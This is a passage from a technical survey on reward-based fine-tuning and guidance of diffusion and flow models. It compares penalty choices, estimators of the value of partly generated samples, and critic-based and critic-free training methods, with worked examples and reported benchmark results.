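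The transport penalty is the squared distance from the base output. The algorithm relies on an optimiser that takes a base output $x$ and finds the $y$ that maximises reward minus penalty. If the reward is concave, this is a convex optimisation problem and standard methods solve it. If the reward depends on few coordinates and does not change too steeply, the optimiser can search those coordinates exhaustively.

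| Reward | KL penalty | Squared-distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, few coordinates | Efficient, from linear tilts | Efficient, by search |
| Concave | Can be intractable, even in one direction | Efficient, by convex optimisation |
| Few coordinates, neither convex nor concave | No general guarantee | Efficient, by search |
| Convex quadratic, many coordinates | Can be intractable | Can be intractable |

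The last transport result applies to a version of the problem that puts a hard limit on the distance instead of penalizing it, and the proof reduces the graph problem MAX-CUT to this version.

Transport is easier for concave rewards partly because it is a less demanding task. Sampling from the KL tilt requires finding the base model's own samples that happen to fit the measurement, which may be rare and scattered. A squared-distance penalty lets the algorithm alter any sample until it fits, whether or not the result still looks like data. For convex rewards in few coordinates, the KL algorithm comes close to the target distribution itself, whereas the search algorithm for transport guarantees only a nearly optimal value of reward minus penalty.

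These results do not carry over directly to the cost $c_b$. For Gaussian data, that cost is quadratic in the displacement, so a concave reward still gives a convex problem. For a general base flow, it need not be convex in $y$, and even evaluating it requires solving a control problem. Learned image rewards are also neither concave nor confined to a few known coordinates. Moitra and colleagues leave fine-tuning as an open question because in that setting the choice of penalty may also change how hard the training problem is to optimise.

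## Estimating the value of a partly generated sample

Under the KL penalty, the value of an intermediate state depends on every clean sample the state could become. The soft value is the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over the posterior, the distribution of clean samples $X_1$ given the state $x$. With the memoryless schedule, the posterior is the distribution of data points that pre-training could have noised into $x$. A flow network gives the posterior mean directly, as $x+(1-t)\,b_t(x)$ for straight-line paths, but not the spread.

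Developers estimate the value in five main ways. They can run the random sampler to the end many times and average the results. They can score the posterior mean, or score the single endpoint that a flow map predicts. They can also train a network to draw random samples from the posterior in one evaluation, or train a critic.

Several of these methods use a few-step network only to estimate value. The sampler the developer wants to improve may be a different network that takes 20 to 50 steps.

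### One state, two outcomes

Suppose the data consist of two equally common points, $+1$ and $-1$, with $r(x)=x$ and $\lambda=1$. An intermediate state at $x=0$ is equally likely to become either point, so its value is

$$\log\big(\tfrac12 e + \tfrac12 e^{-1}\big) = \log\cosh 1 = 0.434.$$

The posterior mean is 0, and so is its reward. The deterministic flow sends every state above zero to $+1$ and every state below zero to $-1$. A state at exactly zero stays there, but any rounding error sends it to $+1$ or $-1$. The reward at the flow's endpoint therefore jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ as the state crosses zero, while the true value changes smoothly.

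| Estimator | Estimate near $x=0$ | Bias against the soft value | Variance | Network evaluations per state | Needs a differentiable reward for the value gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ full random rollouts | Tends to 0.434 | Too low, shrinks as $N$ grows | High if good outcomes are rare | $N$ times the remaining steps | No |
| Reward at the posterior mean | 0 | Permanent, either sign | None | 1 | Yes |
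| Reward at a flow map's endpoint | $+1$ or $-1$ | Permanent, either sign | None | 1 | Yes |
| $N$ one-step random draws | Tends to 0.434 | As for rollouts, plus the network's own error | As for rollouts | $N$ | No |
| Trained critic | 0 or 0.434, depending on its training target | Fitting error | None after training | 1 | No |

The posterior mean fails here because of Jensen's inequality. The exponential is convex, so the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ is at least the exponential of the average $\lambda r$, and the soft value is never below $\lambda$ times the expected reward. The difference, called the Jensen gap, is about $\tfrac12\lambda^2$ times the variance of the reward for small $\lambda$. This gives 0.5 in the example, close to the exact 0.434. The gap measures how much a sampler gains from being able to steer the rest of the generation. In the example, the state is worth more than its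 average outcome because a fine-tuned sampler can steer it towards $+1$.

Nonlinear rewards add a second gap, between the reward of the average sample and the average reward. With $r(x)=x^2$, both clean samples score 1, so the value is 1, but the posterior mean still scores 0. With $r(x)=-x^2$, the value is $-1$ and the estimate of 0 is too high. For photographs, the average of many possible pictures is blurry, and the reward network may never have been trained on such an image.

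A more accurate deterministic prediction cannot close either gap, because a function that returns one clean sample per state returns either $+1$ or $-1$, and the value depends on both. To look ahead properly, a network needs fresh noise as a second input, so that repeated calls from the same state give different outcomes.

### Averaging over full rollouts

The most direct estimator simulates the diffusion from $x$ to the end $N$ times, averages $e^{\lambda r}$ over the finished samples and takes the logarithm. This estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as $N$ grows, but it is biased. Although the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ is an unbiased estimate of $e^{V}$, taking the logarithm makes the estimate of $V$ too low on average.

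In the two-point example, a single rollout gives $+1$ or $-1$, so the estimates average 0, no better than the posterior mean. They average 0.22 with two rollouts, 0.34 with four and 0.41 with sixteen. Individual estimates still have a standard deviation of about 0.19 at $N=16$.

Rare outcomes make the value harder to estimate. Suppose a state leads to a sample with reward 1 in 1% of cases and reward 0 otherwise, with $\lambda=10$. Its value is 5.4, almost entirely because of the rare outcome. A batch of 100 rollouts misses that outcome 37% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. Huang and colleagues cite this kind of variance and the finite-sample bias as drawbacks of methods that target the reward-tilted distribution.

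Rollouts also take a lot of computation. A 50-step sampler that runs 16 rollouts at every step needs about 20,000 network evaluations per finished sample, compared with 800 for one-step draws. Computing the value gradient by differentiating the reward also requires backpropagating through each rollout, which takes a lot of memory.

### The reward at the posterior mean

Scoring the posterior mean takes one evaluation and no extra training, and many guidance methods use it. The best known is diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which moves the sample along the gradient of this score with respect to the state.

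The estimated slope can be much more accurate than the estimated value. In the example, the exact value gradient at $x=0$ is $\frac{t}{(1-t)^2}\tanh\lambda$, and the posterior-mean estimate is $\frac{t}{(1-t)^2}\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the estimated slope is 31% too steep, even though the estimated value captures none of the true value. At $\lambda=5$ the estimated slope is five times the true slope, because the true slope levels off once $+1$ dominates the average, while the estimate keeps growing with $\lambda$.

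Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) build a training method, SQDF, on this approximation in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*. SQDF replaces the soft value of the next state, which in a denoising chain is also the soft Q-function, with the reward at the posterior mean, so it doesn't need to train a value network. It then differentiates the reward through a single denoising step.

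The approximation is worst early in denoising, when a state could still lead to almost any final sample. SQDF therefore discounts the reward signal at early steps. With 50 steps and a discount factor of 0.9, the reward's weight at the first denoising step is $0.9^{49}$, or about 0.006, while the KL penalty keeps its full weight. Fine-tuning so hardly changes the early steps from the base model, and its target is no longer exactly the reward-tilted distribution. Without the discount, the model eventually reached a higher aesthetic score but lost much more diversity and agreement with the prompt.

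### The reward at a deterministic endpoint

SQDF's second remedy is to score the output of a consistency model instead of the posterior mean. This raised the aesthetic score of fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 7.10 to 7.87. Diversity fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.58 on one measure and from 0.59 to 0.56 on another.

A consistency model learns where the deterministic flow ends, which in the two-point example is $+1$ or $-1$ and not the mean of 0, although Kang and colleagues describe its prediction as a more accurate posterior mean. The gain more likely comes from having the reward network score a realistic image instead of a blur. The ablation measured the reward that training reached, so it does not show that the value estimates became more accurate. Predicting the endpoint with two steps of a deterministic sampler also beat the posterior mean. Four steps made training unstable, which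 Kang and colleagues attribute to high variance in the gradients.

One large Euler step along the flow gives the posterior mean $x+(1-t)\,b_t(x)$, and taking many smaller steps approaches the flow map's endpoint. Huang and colleagues use this relation to rank approximations from coarse to fine, with DPS at the coarse end and their own method, Flow Map Reward Guidance, one level finer.

Finer steps improve the estimate only for the deterministic control problem, where the gradient of the endpoint reward matches the optimal control up to an error of order $\lambda^2$. As an estimate of the soft value, the endpoint reward generally has an error of order $\lambda$, because one endpoint's reward differs from the average reward over the posterior. In the two-point example, solving the flow more accurately makes the estimate worse. The posterior mean is off by 0.434, and the exact endpoint is off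 by 0.566 on one side of zero and 1.434 on the other. The right estimator therefore depends on the penalty. Huang and colleagues can compute their guidance along a single path because their control problem has no noise.

The $\lambda^2$ result also assumes a smooth flow map. With two-point data, the endpoint changes only when the state crosses zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction in which to steer.

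In practice, this estimator raises rewards with few network evaluations. Huang and colleagues steered a flow map distilled from the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev and tested it on GenEval, which uses object detectors to check whether an image contains the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Steering raised the score from 0.668 to 0.770 with 20 network evaluations and to 0.800 with 100. A many-particle method designed to sample from the reward-tilted distribution needed 1,400 evaluations to reach 0.771.

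Those results depend on stopping the guidance early. Steering only during the first quarter of the path, from $t=0$ to $t=0.25$, improved GenEval at every budget, but steering all the way to the end produced visible over-optimisation artefacts. GenEval measures whether images match their prompts, not how close the outputs are to the reward-tilted distribution, so a deterministic look-ahead can score well on it even with a poor estimate of the soft value.

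### Learning to draw from the posterior in one step

Meta Flow Maps, from Potaptchik and colleagues, keep the single jump and restore the randomness. For every state $x$ and time $t$, there is a flow that carries Gaussian noise to the posterior for that state. A Meta Flow Map is one network that learns the flow maps of all these flows at once. It takes the state, the time and a fresh noise vector $\epsilon$, and returns a clean sample,

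$$x_1 = \Phi(\epsilon;\, t, x).$$

In the two-point example, half of the noise vectors would give $+1$ and the other half $-1$.

Training this network from data requires only one completion of each state. The developer takes a data point $x_1$ and noises it twice, independently. The first noisy copy, at time $t$, is the state the network conditions on. The second, at a separate time $s$, is a point on the inner path from noise to $x_1$, and the network learns the velocity of that path. Given the first copy, $x_1$ is by construction one random draw from the posterior, so over many examples the network learns the whole posterior distribution, just as an ordinary flow model learns the distribution of the data. A self-distillation loss then trains it to cover the inner path in one jump.

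A developer who already has a flow model can distil the network from it, using a 2025 technique called GLASS Flows. The state and the point on the inner path are two independent noisy views of the same clean sample. A suitable weighted average of them is equivalent to a single, less noisy view at a later time $t^*$, which the existing network can already denoise. For straight-line paths,

$$\Big(\frac{t^*}{1-t^*}\Big)^2 = \Big(\frac{t}{1-t}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{s}{1-s}\Big)^2,$$

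so two views at time 0.5 combine into one at about 0.59. On its own, GLASS Flows has to solve the inner flow in many steps for every draw, and the distilled network replaces those steps with one.

Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026) independently developed the same kind of network in *Diamond Maps* and call it a Posterior Diamond Map. They also show that stopping its inner flow early and applying a simple rescaling gives an exact random step to a later intermediate state. Noising the clean sample back to that time also works in theory, but it accumulated more error in their tests.

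The added randomness reduces image quality somewhat. Potaptchik and colleagues trained their Meta Flow Map on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, starting from a deterministic flow map. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better samples. The Meta Flow Map scored 3.72 with one step and 1.97 with four, compared with 2.16 and 1.51 for the deterministic map.

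The most direct test of value estimation used noised photographs of tabby cats. Each one's reference value came from 200 random rollouts of 200 steps, scored by ImageReward, a learned predictor of human preference. The lower-compute estimates also used 200 samples per noised photograph, drawn from either the Meta Flow Map or GLASS Flows. The Meta Flow Map's estimates correlated more strongly with the reference values at every noise level and compute budget tested, and the difference was largest when each sample was limited to one network evaluation.

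Both papers call their estimators consistent, but this assumes a perfect network. If an imperfect network returned $+1$ in 55% of draws instead of 50%, the two-point estimate would converge to 0.507 instead of 0.434, and more draws would not correct the error.

### From random draws to a value gradient

Steering a sampler requires the value gradient, and random draws provide it in two ways. The first needs only reward scores. For straight-line paths, the formula of Potaptchik and colleagues simplifies to

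$$\nabla V_t(x) = \frac{t}{(1-t)^2}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[X_1 e^{\lambda r(X_1)}\mid X_t=x\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(X_1)}\mid X_t=x\big]} - \mathbb{E}\big[X_1\mid X_t = x\big]\right).$$

The gradient points from the average clean sample towards the reward-weighted average. In the two-point example, these averages are 0 and $\tanh 1 = 0.762$, which gives the exact slope. To estimate the gradient, the developer replaces the reward-weighted average with a weighted sum over $N$ draws, with weights proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$.

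The second way differentiates the reward through the network,

$$\nabla V_t(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,\lambda\,\nabla_x\, r\big(\Phi(\epsilon_i;t,x)\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of draw $i$. This needs a differentiable reward and an outcome that varies smoothly with the state. The exact map for two-point data is a step function, so here too the derivative is zero almost everywhere, and only the score-based formula recovers the slope.

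Both estimates are consistent but biased, because each is a ratio of two sample averages. With one draw, the weight is always 1, so the score-based estimate does not depend on the reward, and its average in the example is zero. With four draws, the weighted mean averages 0.62 instead of 0.76. The derivative-based estimate depends on the reward even with one draw, but it then estimates the gradient of the expected reward, without the Jensen gap.

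*Meta Flow Maps* uses "unbiased" to describe its fine-tuning objective, not these estimates. Multiplying the equation for the optimal velocity by $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r}]$ removes the division and leaves a condition made of plain averages, which a single draw estimates without bias. A sampler trained on this condition can reach the correct velocity even with one draw per update, although the updates may be noisy.

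Neither gradient estimate was consistently better in experiments. On a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with 128 draws, the score-based version reduced the distance to the exact target from 2.49 to 0.29, and the derivative-based version reduced it to 0.51. On handwritten digits, the derivative-based version was much better. On ImageNet, the score-based version consistently did worse than a simple search over candidate samples. The high dimension of images is probably one reason, since a weighted average of a few images has random error in every coordinate, and the reward may depend on only a few coordinates.

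Potaptchik and colleagues also show that, with $K$ steps and $N$ draws per step, the KL divergence of the steered sampler's distribution from the reward-tilted distribution is at most $C(1/K + 1/N)$. The constant $C$ grows exponentially with the dimension, so for images the bound gives the rate at which the error shrinks but does not guarantee that the error is small.

Their most striking result is from steering ImageNet samples towards a photograph of a tabby cat. Using one draw per step, derivative-based steering reached a higher average reward than keeping the best of 1,000 generated images, with over 100 times fewer network evaluations. Scores from reward models not used for steering did not fall, which is evidence against reward hacking. But with one draw, the method follows the gradient of the expected reward, so the result is evidence for low-compute random look-ahead, not for accurate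 soft values.

### Adding noise to an ordinary flow map

Training a posterior sampler takes extra work, and many developers already have an ordinary flow map. Weighted Diamond Maps, the second design by Holderrieth and colleagues, make that map's output random without retraining. The method adds noise to the state $x_t$, which takes it back to an earlier time $t'$, and then uses the map to jump from there to the data.

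The resulting samples do not follow the posterior. In the two-point example, the state $x=0.25$ at $t=0.5$ becomes $+1$ with probability 73%. Going back to $t'=0.25$ and jumping gives $+1$ only 57% of the time, while going back to $t'=0.45$ gives $+1$ 76% of the time. Adding too much noise erases the state's information about the final sample, and adding too little makes the jump nearly deterministic.

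The method corrects this with importance weights. Each clean sample $z$ gets a higher weight if $x_t$ is a plausible noisy version of it, through the term $-\|x_t - t z\|^2/2(1-t)^2$. Further terms use scores from the flow model to correct for how the method chose the earlier state. With all of these terms, the estimates of the value and its gradient are consistent if the networks and integrals are exact. In the paper's example, which rewards blueness, almost the whole picture turned blue without the correction but stayed realistic with it.

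In their experiments on high-resolution images, Holderrieth and colleagues drop most of this correction from the weights and weight each draw by its reward alone, because the extra terms grow with the number of dimensions and swamp the reward. They keep the other terms in the gradient but rescale each one to the same length. The theorem does not cover this version, so the image results show how well a heuristic based on the estimator works.

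On GenEval, steering a flow map distilled from FLUX.1-dev with 64 draws at each of ten steps raised the score from 0.57 to 0.79. Choosing the best of 64 independent images gave 0.75, and steering by the deterministic endpoint gave 0.74. Steering with 64 draws took 483 seconds per image, compared with 11 for the unsteered map and 703 for best-of-64. On SANA-Sprint, a smaller few-step model, steering raised the score from 0.70 to 0.83 and took 10 seconds per image.

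Random look-ahead seems to score better than the deterministic endpoint here, but Huang and colleagues reached 0.80 with a deterministic method and far fewer evaluations. The unsteered flow map scored 0.57 in one paper and 0.67 in the other, so the setups differ and the scores alone don't show whether randomness helps. Neither paper's GenEval test measures how accurate the value estimates are.

Holderrieth and colleagues expect posterior samplers to need fewer draws than the weighted version, because the samplers' weights depend only on the reward. Both designs still have high variance when the base model rarely produces high-reward samples.

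### Predicting a number or predicting an endpoint

A trained critic does the averaging during training, after which one evaluation gives the value. The quantity it learns depends on the target it is fitted to. In the two-point example, a critic fitted by squared error to the final reward learns the expected reward, 0, while one fitted to $e^{\lambda r}$ learns 1.543, whose logarithm is the soft value, 0.434.

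Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VaRL*, compared such a critic with a predicted endpoint. Their method trains a student network to predict, from an intermediate state, the finished sample that the current sampler will reach. Applying the reward model to this prediction gives a value estimate, so the student never has to learn what the reward model already computes. They measured both estimators by explained variance,

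$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r - \hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)},$$

where $r$ is the reward that the finished sample received and $\hat V$ is the estimate. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a constant scores 0.

The critic, a value head that outputs a single number, levelled off near 0.4. The endpoint estimate started near 0.5 and improved as the student trained. At the start, the student has the pre-trained weights and predicts the endpoint in one Euler step, so its initial score, which is already higher than the trained critic's, is essentially that of the posterior mean.

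The sampler in this comparison is deterministic, so the state and the prompt determine the final reward, and a good enough critic could reach 1. The value head's plateau therefore reflects how hard the prediction is to learn rather than randomness in the outcome. With a random sampler the ceiling would be lower, because part of the reward would depend on noise that has not yet been drawn. A deterministic endpoint could also lose its advantage there, since it would again ignore the spread of outcomes. The comparison is one diagnostic with one type of value head, so it does not show that critics do worse in general.

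Explained variance also ignores constant offsets and does not measure the accuracy of the slope, which VaRL uses to train its sampler. Guo and colleagues bound the error in the slope under smoothness conditions. If the student's endpoint is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in a neighbourhood of the state, the bound contains a term proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, because even a small error can change sharply between nearby states. Making the endpoint 100 times more accurate therefore reduces that term only tenfold.

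VaRL measures the value of the current sampler, so the student needs continued training as the sampler changes. The soft value is defined with respect to the base model, so it stays fixed throughout fine-tuning. A network that samples the base model's posterior can therefore be used for the whole run and reused with any other reward.

For the 28-step FLUX.1-dev sampler, VaRL raised the score on a version of the HPSv2 preference model from 0.308 to 0.423. ReFL, an earlier method that scores one-step endpoint predictions and can only use nearly finished states, reached 0.385 in previously published results. VaRL applied its updates to the noisier half of the path, where one-step predictions are least reliable and the layout of the image forms.

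## Training the sampler from a value function

Fine-tuning methods differ in whether and how they estimate the value of intermediate states. Some train a critic on these states and use it to steer or train the sampler. Others have no critic, and train the sampler to match an estimate of the value gradient that they compute anew along each path. Policy-gradient methods do neither, and credit every step of a run with the run's final reward. It seems reasonable to call a method value-based if its training signal at an intermediate state depends on an estimate of how good that state is. Policy-gradient methods are not value-based by this definition, although their average update contains a value gradient.

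### Policy gradients

DDPO, an early example for diffusion models, maximises the expected final reward. It has no KL penalty, while the otherwise similar DPOK uses one to penalise departures from the pre-trained model (Gao, Zha and Zhou, 2025, *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning*). Flow-GRPO applied the approach to flow models. It replaces the deterministic flow with an equivalent diffusion, so that each step has a probability, and then compares each sample with others from the same prompt (Sohal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *DIA*). According to *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), this comparison replaces a separate value network.

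With $N$ samples for one prompt, rewards $r_i$ and average reward $\bar r$, the basic loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (r_i-\bar r)\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\log q_\theta\big(x^i_{k+1}\mid x^i_k\big).$$

Suppose the sampler makes four images from one prompt, with rewards 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. The average $\bar r$ is 0.3, so the two middle images contribute nothing to the update. The update raises the probability of every step that led to the best image and lowers the probability of every step that led to the worst. Each step is Gaussian, $x_{k+1} = \mu_k + \sigma_k\varepsilon_k$, so raising its probability means moving the mean $\mu_k$ in the direction of the noise $\varepsilon_k$ that the sampler drew. The average $\bar r$ is a crude value estimate for the prompt only, since it is the same at every step and for every intermediate state.

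The value gradient appears only after averaging over many runs. Write $\bar V_k(x)$ for the expected final reward from $x$ under the current sampler, with no exponential and no penalty. Stein's identity, a standard result about Gaussian noise, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_K)\,\varepsilon_k\mid x_k\big] = \sigma_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\bar V_{k+1}(x_{k+1})\mid x_k\big].$$

So on average, the policy gradient moves each mean along the gradient of the expected reward. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to connect policy gradients to methods that differentiate the reward. But the noise in a single run points in a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the reward indicates only whether to move along that direction or against it, so it takes many runs to find a usable direction.

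### Training against a critic

A critic can supply a direction at every step. Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *VARD*, first run the base model and fit a network $\bar V_\phi$ to the final rewards by squared error, using states from all along each path. They then train the sampler with the loss

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\bar V_\phi(x_{k+1}) + \eta\,\|x_{k+1}-x^{0}_{k+1}\|^2\Big],$$

where $x_{k+1}$ comes from the fine-tuned sampler and $x^0_{k+1}$ from the base model, both starting from the same $x_k$.

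Each update starts by running the fine-tuned and base models for one step from $x_k$. The critic scores the fine-tuned model's new state, and backpropagation through the critic gives the direction that raises this score. The penalty pulls the new state towards the base model's. Averaged over the noise, the two effects balance when the fine-tuned mean differs from the base mean by $\nabla\bar V_\phi/(2\eta)$. For example, if the critic's slope is 0.4 and $\eta=1$, the mean should move by 0.2. The critic then trains on new runs from the updated sampler, because it has to predict the current sampler's rewards.

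This procedure works for rewards that have no gradient, since only the critic has to be differentiable. Dai and colleagues used it to make a protein generator produce more beta-sheets, a type of folded structure that the base model rarely made. But VARD doesn't target the reward-tilted distribution. The optimal shift for that distribution is proportional to the noise variance $\sigma_k^2$, while VARD's shift doesn't depend on it. VARD's squared-distance penalty amounts to a KL penalty with weight $2\eta\sigma_k^2$, which almost vanishes in the late, nearly noise-free steps. The critic also learns the expected reward rather than the soft value.

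Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the HPSv2 preference score and tested it on unseen prompts. The base model scored 0.270, DDPO 0.247 and VARD 0.359. The DDPO figure comes from earlier papers, so the runs may differ in more than the algorithm. DRaFT-1 scored 0.347 without a critic, by backpropagating the reward through only the final denoising step. Most of VARD's lead over DDPO could therefore come from using reward gradients, and the remaining 0.012 from the critic.

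VARD trains the critic alongside the sampler, which adds to the memory that fine-tuning already needs. *Value Matching* trains only a value network and uses it to guide the unchanged base model. The developer can choose the network's size independently of the base model's. The network learns from the guided sampler's paths, so it can explore high-reward regions outside the original data. On image and molecule generation, the method performed comparably to fine-tuning while using less than 5% of the memory. Sampling takes more compute, however, because it requires running the value network as well as the base model.

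In *Value-as-Return*, Sun, Huang and colleagues train a critic to predict from a noisy image how good the final image will be. The sampler then generates several short continuations of the same path, and the critic ranks them before the images are finished. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough model capacity, the result is equivalent to training a diffusion model on the reward-tilted distribution. This guarantee is stronger than VARD's, but it depends on learning the optimal value function. Using the current sampler's expected reward instead would lead to a different target.

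### Credit for individual denoising steps

Denoising Intermediate Advantage (DIA), by Sohal and colleagues, adds a critic to an existing policy gradient to fine-tune diffusion models that control robots. At each moment, such a model denoises a short sequence of movements, the robot carries them out, and the environment returns a reward. An earlier method, DPPO, computes a single advantage for the finished movements, which measures how much better they turned out than expected in that situation. It then assigns this advantage to every denoising step, scaled only by a fixed weight that depends on the step's depth.

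DIA trains a second critic, $\bar V_k(s,x_k)$, to predict the value of the finished movements from the half-denoised ones, $x_k$, in situation $s$. The credit for a step is the change in this prediction:

$$A_k = \bar V_{k+1}(s,x_{k+1}) - \bar V_k(s,x_k).$$

If a step raises the predicted value from 5 to 7, its credit is $+2$, whatever happens later. In practice, DIA also includes discounted value changes from the following steps, which reduces its dependence on the critic. It then adds the result to DPPO's advantage.

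If the values are exact, the inner credit does not change the average direction of the policy gradient. A later step's expected credit is zero before that step is taken, so including it in an earlier step's credit only adds noise, which the critic removes. Any improvement should therefore come from more reliable updates, or perhaps from larger ones, since adding a second estimate of the same gradient also increases the average update size.

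In the experiments, both methods started from the same pre-trained robot policy. On a two-armed transport task, DIA reached a return of 438.5 with a 91% success rate, and DPPO reached 356.1 with 90%. Since the success rates were nearly equal, DIA's higher return means that its robot finished earlier. On a kitchen task, none of the demonstrations showed the full sequence of four subtasks. DIA completed that sequence in 69% of trials and DPPO in none.

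Sohal and colleagues also replaced the critic's changes with random numbers of the same size. Averaged over five runs on the transport task, the training reward was 299 with the random changes, 318 for DPPO and 375 for DIA. So the gain doesn't come from perturbing the updates. This is the cleanest comparison of the group, because the critic is the main difference and DIA takes only 2–5% longer per iteration. But it concerns robot movements with a few dozen dimensions, and a value function is probably easier to learn for those than for images. The image critic that Guo and colleagues tested against VaRL explained only about 40% of the variance in final rewards.

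### Fitting the critic to rewards or to its own predictions

VARD's critic learns by regression on final rewards. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) also trains its critic this way, but without running the sampler. It adds noise to a clean sample and trains the critic to predict the clean sample's reward from the noisy version. This critic also learns an expected reward. The gradient of the expected reward matches that of the soft value to leading order in $\lambda$, so the approach suits small reward scales.

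Regression on $e^{\lambda r}$, which Uehara and colleagues describe as a way to learn the soft value itself, has the right minimum, but its loss weights states very unevenly. A small error $\delta$ in $V$ adds about $e^{2V}\delta^2$ to the loss, so the same error adds about 22,000 times as much at a state whose value is higher by 5. The critic can therefore be badly wrong at ordinary states with little effect on the loss.

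Both of these methods must know the reward of a finished sample. Bootstrapping instead trains the critic at $x_k$ on its own prediction at $x_{k+1}$. For the soft value, the loss is

$$\big(e^{V_\phi(x_k)} - e^{V_{\bar\phi}(x_{k+1})}\big)^2,$$

where $\bar\phi$ marks a copy of the weights that the update treats as fixed. The true reward enters only at the last step and spreads backwards through the critic. Each target varies only with the noise of one step instead of the whole remaining path, so the updates are less noisy. But the target is itself a guess, and it moves when the critic changes.

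The following example shows how this can diverge. An early state always leads to a late state, which always earns a reward of 0. For simplicity, the critic learns the plain expected reward. It has a single weight $w$, and predicts $w$ at the early state and $2w$ at the late one. If $w=1$, the prediction at the early state is 1 and its target is 2, so an update there raises $w$, which also raises the target above 2. With learning rate $\alpha$, each such update multiplies $w$ by $1+\alpha$, although the correct value is 0. An update at the late state uses the true reward as its target and multiplies $w$ by $1-4\alpha$, so training on both states equally often brings $w$ to zero. If more than 80% of the updates use the early state, $w$ grows without limit.

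Regression can't fail in this way, because its targets don't depend on the critic. The example requires both a network that shares weights between states and a training distribution that differs from that of the sampler's own paths, which visit every step once. The two distributions differ when a developer trains more heavily on noisy states or reuses paths from another sampler. Fitting a separate critic for each step, from the last step backwards, also keeps the targets fixed while each critic is trained, but an error at one step carries into the target for the step before it.

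Diffusion samplers need bootstrapping less than robots do, because a run lasts only tens of steps and always ends with a reward. When Sohal and colleagues treated the robot's entire history as one long chain of denoising steps and bootstrapped through it, the training reward on the transport task fell from 375 to 235.

Gao and colleagues bootstrap in continuous time. An action that lasts an instant hardly affects the value, so the usual $Q$ tends to $V$ and no longer distinguishes between actions. They use the rate of change instead, a function written as a small $q$. At a state $x$ and time $t$, the sampler chooses an action $a$, which stands in for the score, and a critic $J$ predicts the value. With next state $x'$ and time step $\Delta t$, the error is

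$$G = J(t+\Delta t,x') - J(t,x) + \big(\hat c(t,x,a) - q(t,x,a)\big)\,\Delta t .$$

The term $\hat c$ is the negative of the running penalty for departing from the data's score, and $q$ is proportional to the logarithm of the policy's density. The condition $G = 0$ is path consistency over one short step. Each update simulates a full path, sums the squared errors over all steps with the next value held fixed at each step, and adjusts both the critic and the policy to reduce the sum.

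Gao and colleagues prove that this converges if some measure of distance from the solution always shrinks under the average update. They leave open whether that condition holds for neural networks. The condition fails in the one-weight example when the early state gets too many updates.

They compared q-learning with DPOK on 300 points arranged in a spiral, with a reward for staying inside a strip. Both methods started from the same pre-trained network and reached an average reward of 0.80. With a good pre-trained model, their KL divergences from the data were nearly equal (0.39 for q-learning and 0.38 for DPOK), but with a poor one, the divergence was 0.42 for q-learning and 1.03 for DPOK. On small images, where the reward was the size of the compressed file, q-learning had a better Fréchet inception distance than DPOK at equal reward (26.6 against 77.9), but took about eight hours, compared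 with about four for DPOK.

These numbers provide little evidence about critics. DPOK's penalty keeps the sampler near the pre-trained model, whereas the q-learning penalty keeps it near the training data, which the algorithm uses at every step. The two methods perform equally well when the pre-trained model is good, so keeping the sampler near the training data probably explains most of the gap.

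### A convergence guarantee with exact values

Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024), in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, prove that policy iteration converges for a random denoising chain. Each round starts from the current sampler's value function, which includes future penalties.

With a penalty weight $\beta_k$ and values on the scale of the reward, it then chooses the mean $m$ of every step to maximise

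$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(m+\sigma_k\varepsilon)\big] - \frac{\beta_k}{2\sigma_k^2}\,\|m-\mu_p\|^2 .$$

This expression can have several peaks if the value function does, but its maximum is unique if the value function's upward curvature is at most $L$ and $\beta_k > L\sigma_k^2$. The penalty is a downward-curving parabola, and under these conditions its curvature outweighs the value function's. Improving the sampler changes the value function in the next round, so the curvature must stay bounded throughout. Han and colleagues prove that it does for large enough penalties, and that the algorithm converges to the best sampler at a linear rate, meaning that each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error. If the fraction were one half, ten rounds would reduce the error about a thousandfold.

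The theorem assumes that the reward function is known and that the penalties are sufficiently large. Since $\beta_k$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$, the theorem covers only fairly mild fine-tuning. The basic result also assumes exact values and exact maximisation, with neural networks treated as an extension, so it gives no guarantee for VARD or q-learning when the critic is poorly fitted. The limiting sampler is the best one with Gaussian steps and the original starting noise, which may not produce the reward-tilted distribution exactly in a short chain.

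### Adjoint Matching

Adjoint Matching does without a critic by sending the reward gradient back along each path. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues start from the fact that the optimal control is $u^*_t = \sigma_t\nabla V_t$, and train the control by regression on an estimate $g_t$ of the value gradient:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\big\|u_\theta(X_t,t) - \sigma_t\,g_t\big\|^2\,dt .$$

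At the end of the path, $g_1 = \lambda\nabla r(X_1)$. To find $g_t$ at an earlier time, imagine nudging the state slightly and letting the path continue with the same noise. The base drift $a_t$ stretches or shrinks the nudge along the way, and the surviving nudge changes the reward. By the chain rule, the gradient travels backwards according to

$$\dot g_t = -(\nabla a_t)^\top g_t .$$

This is the lean version. The full version also accounts for the control's response to the nudge, which adds

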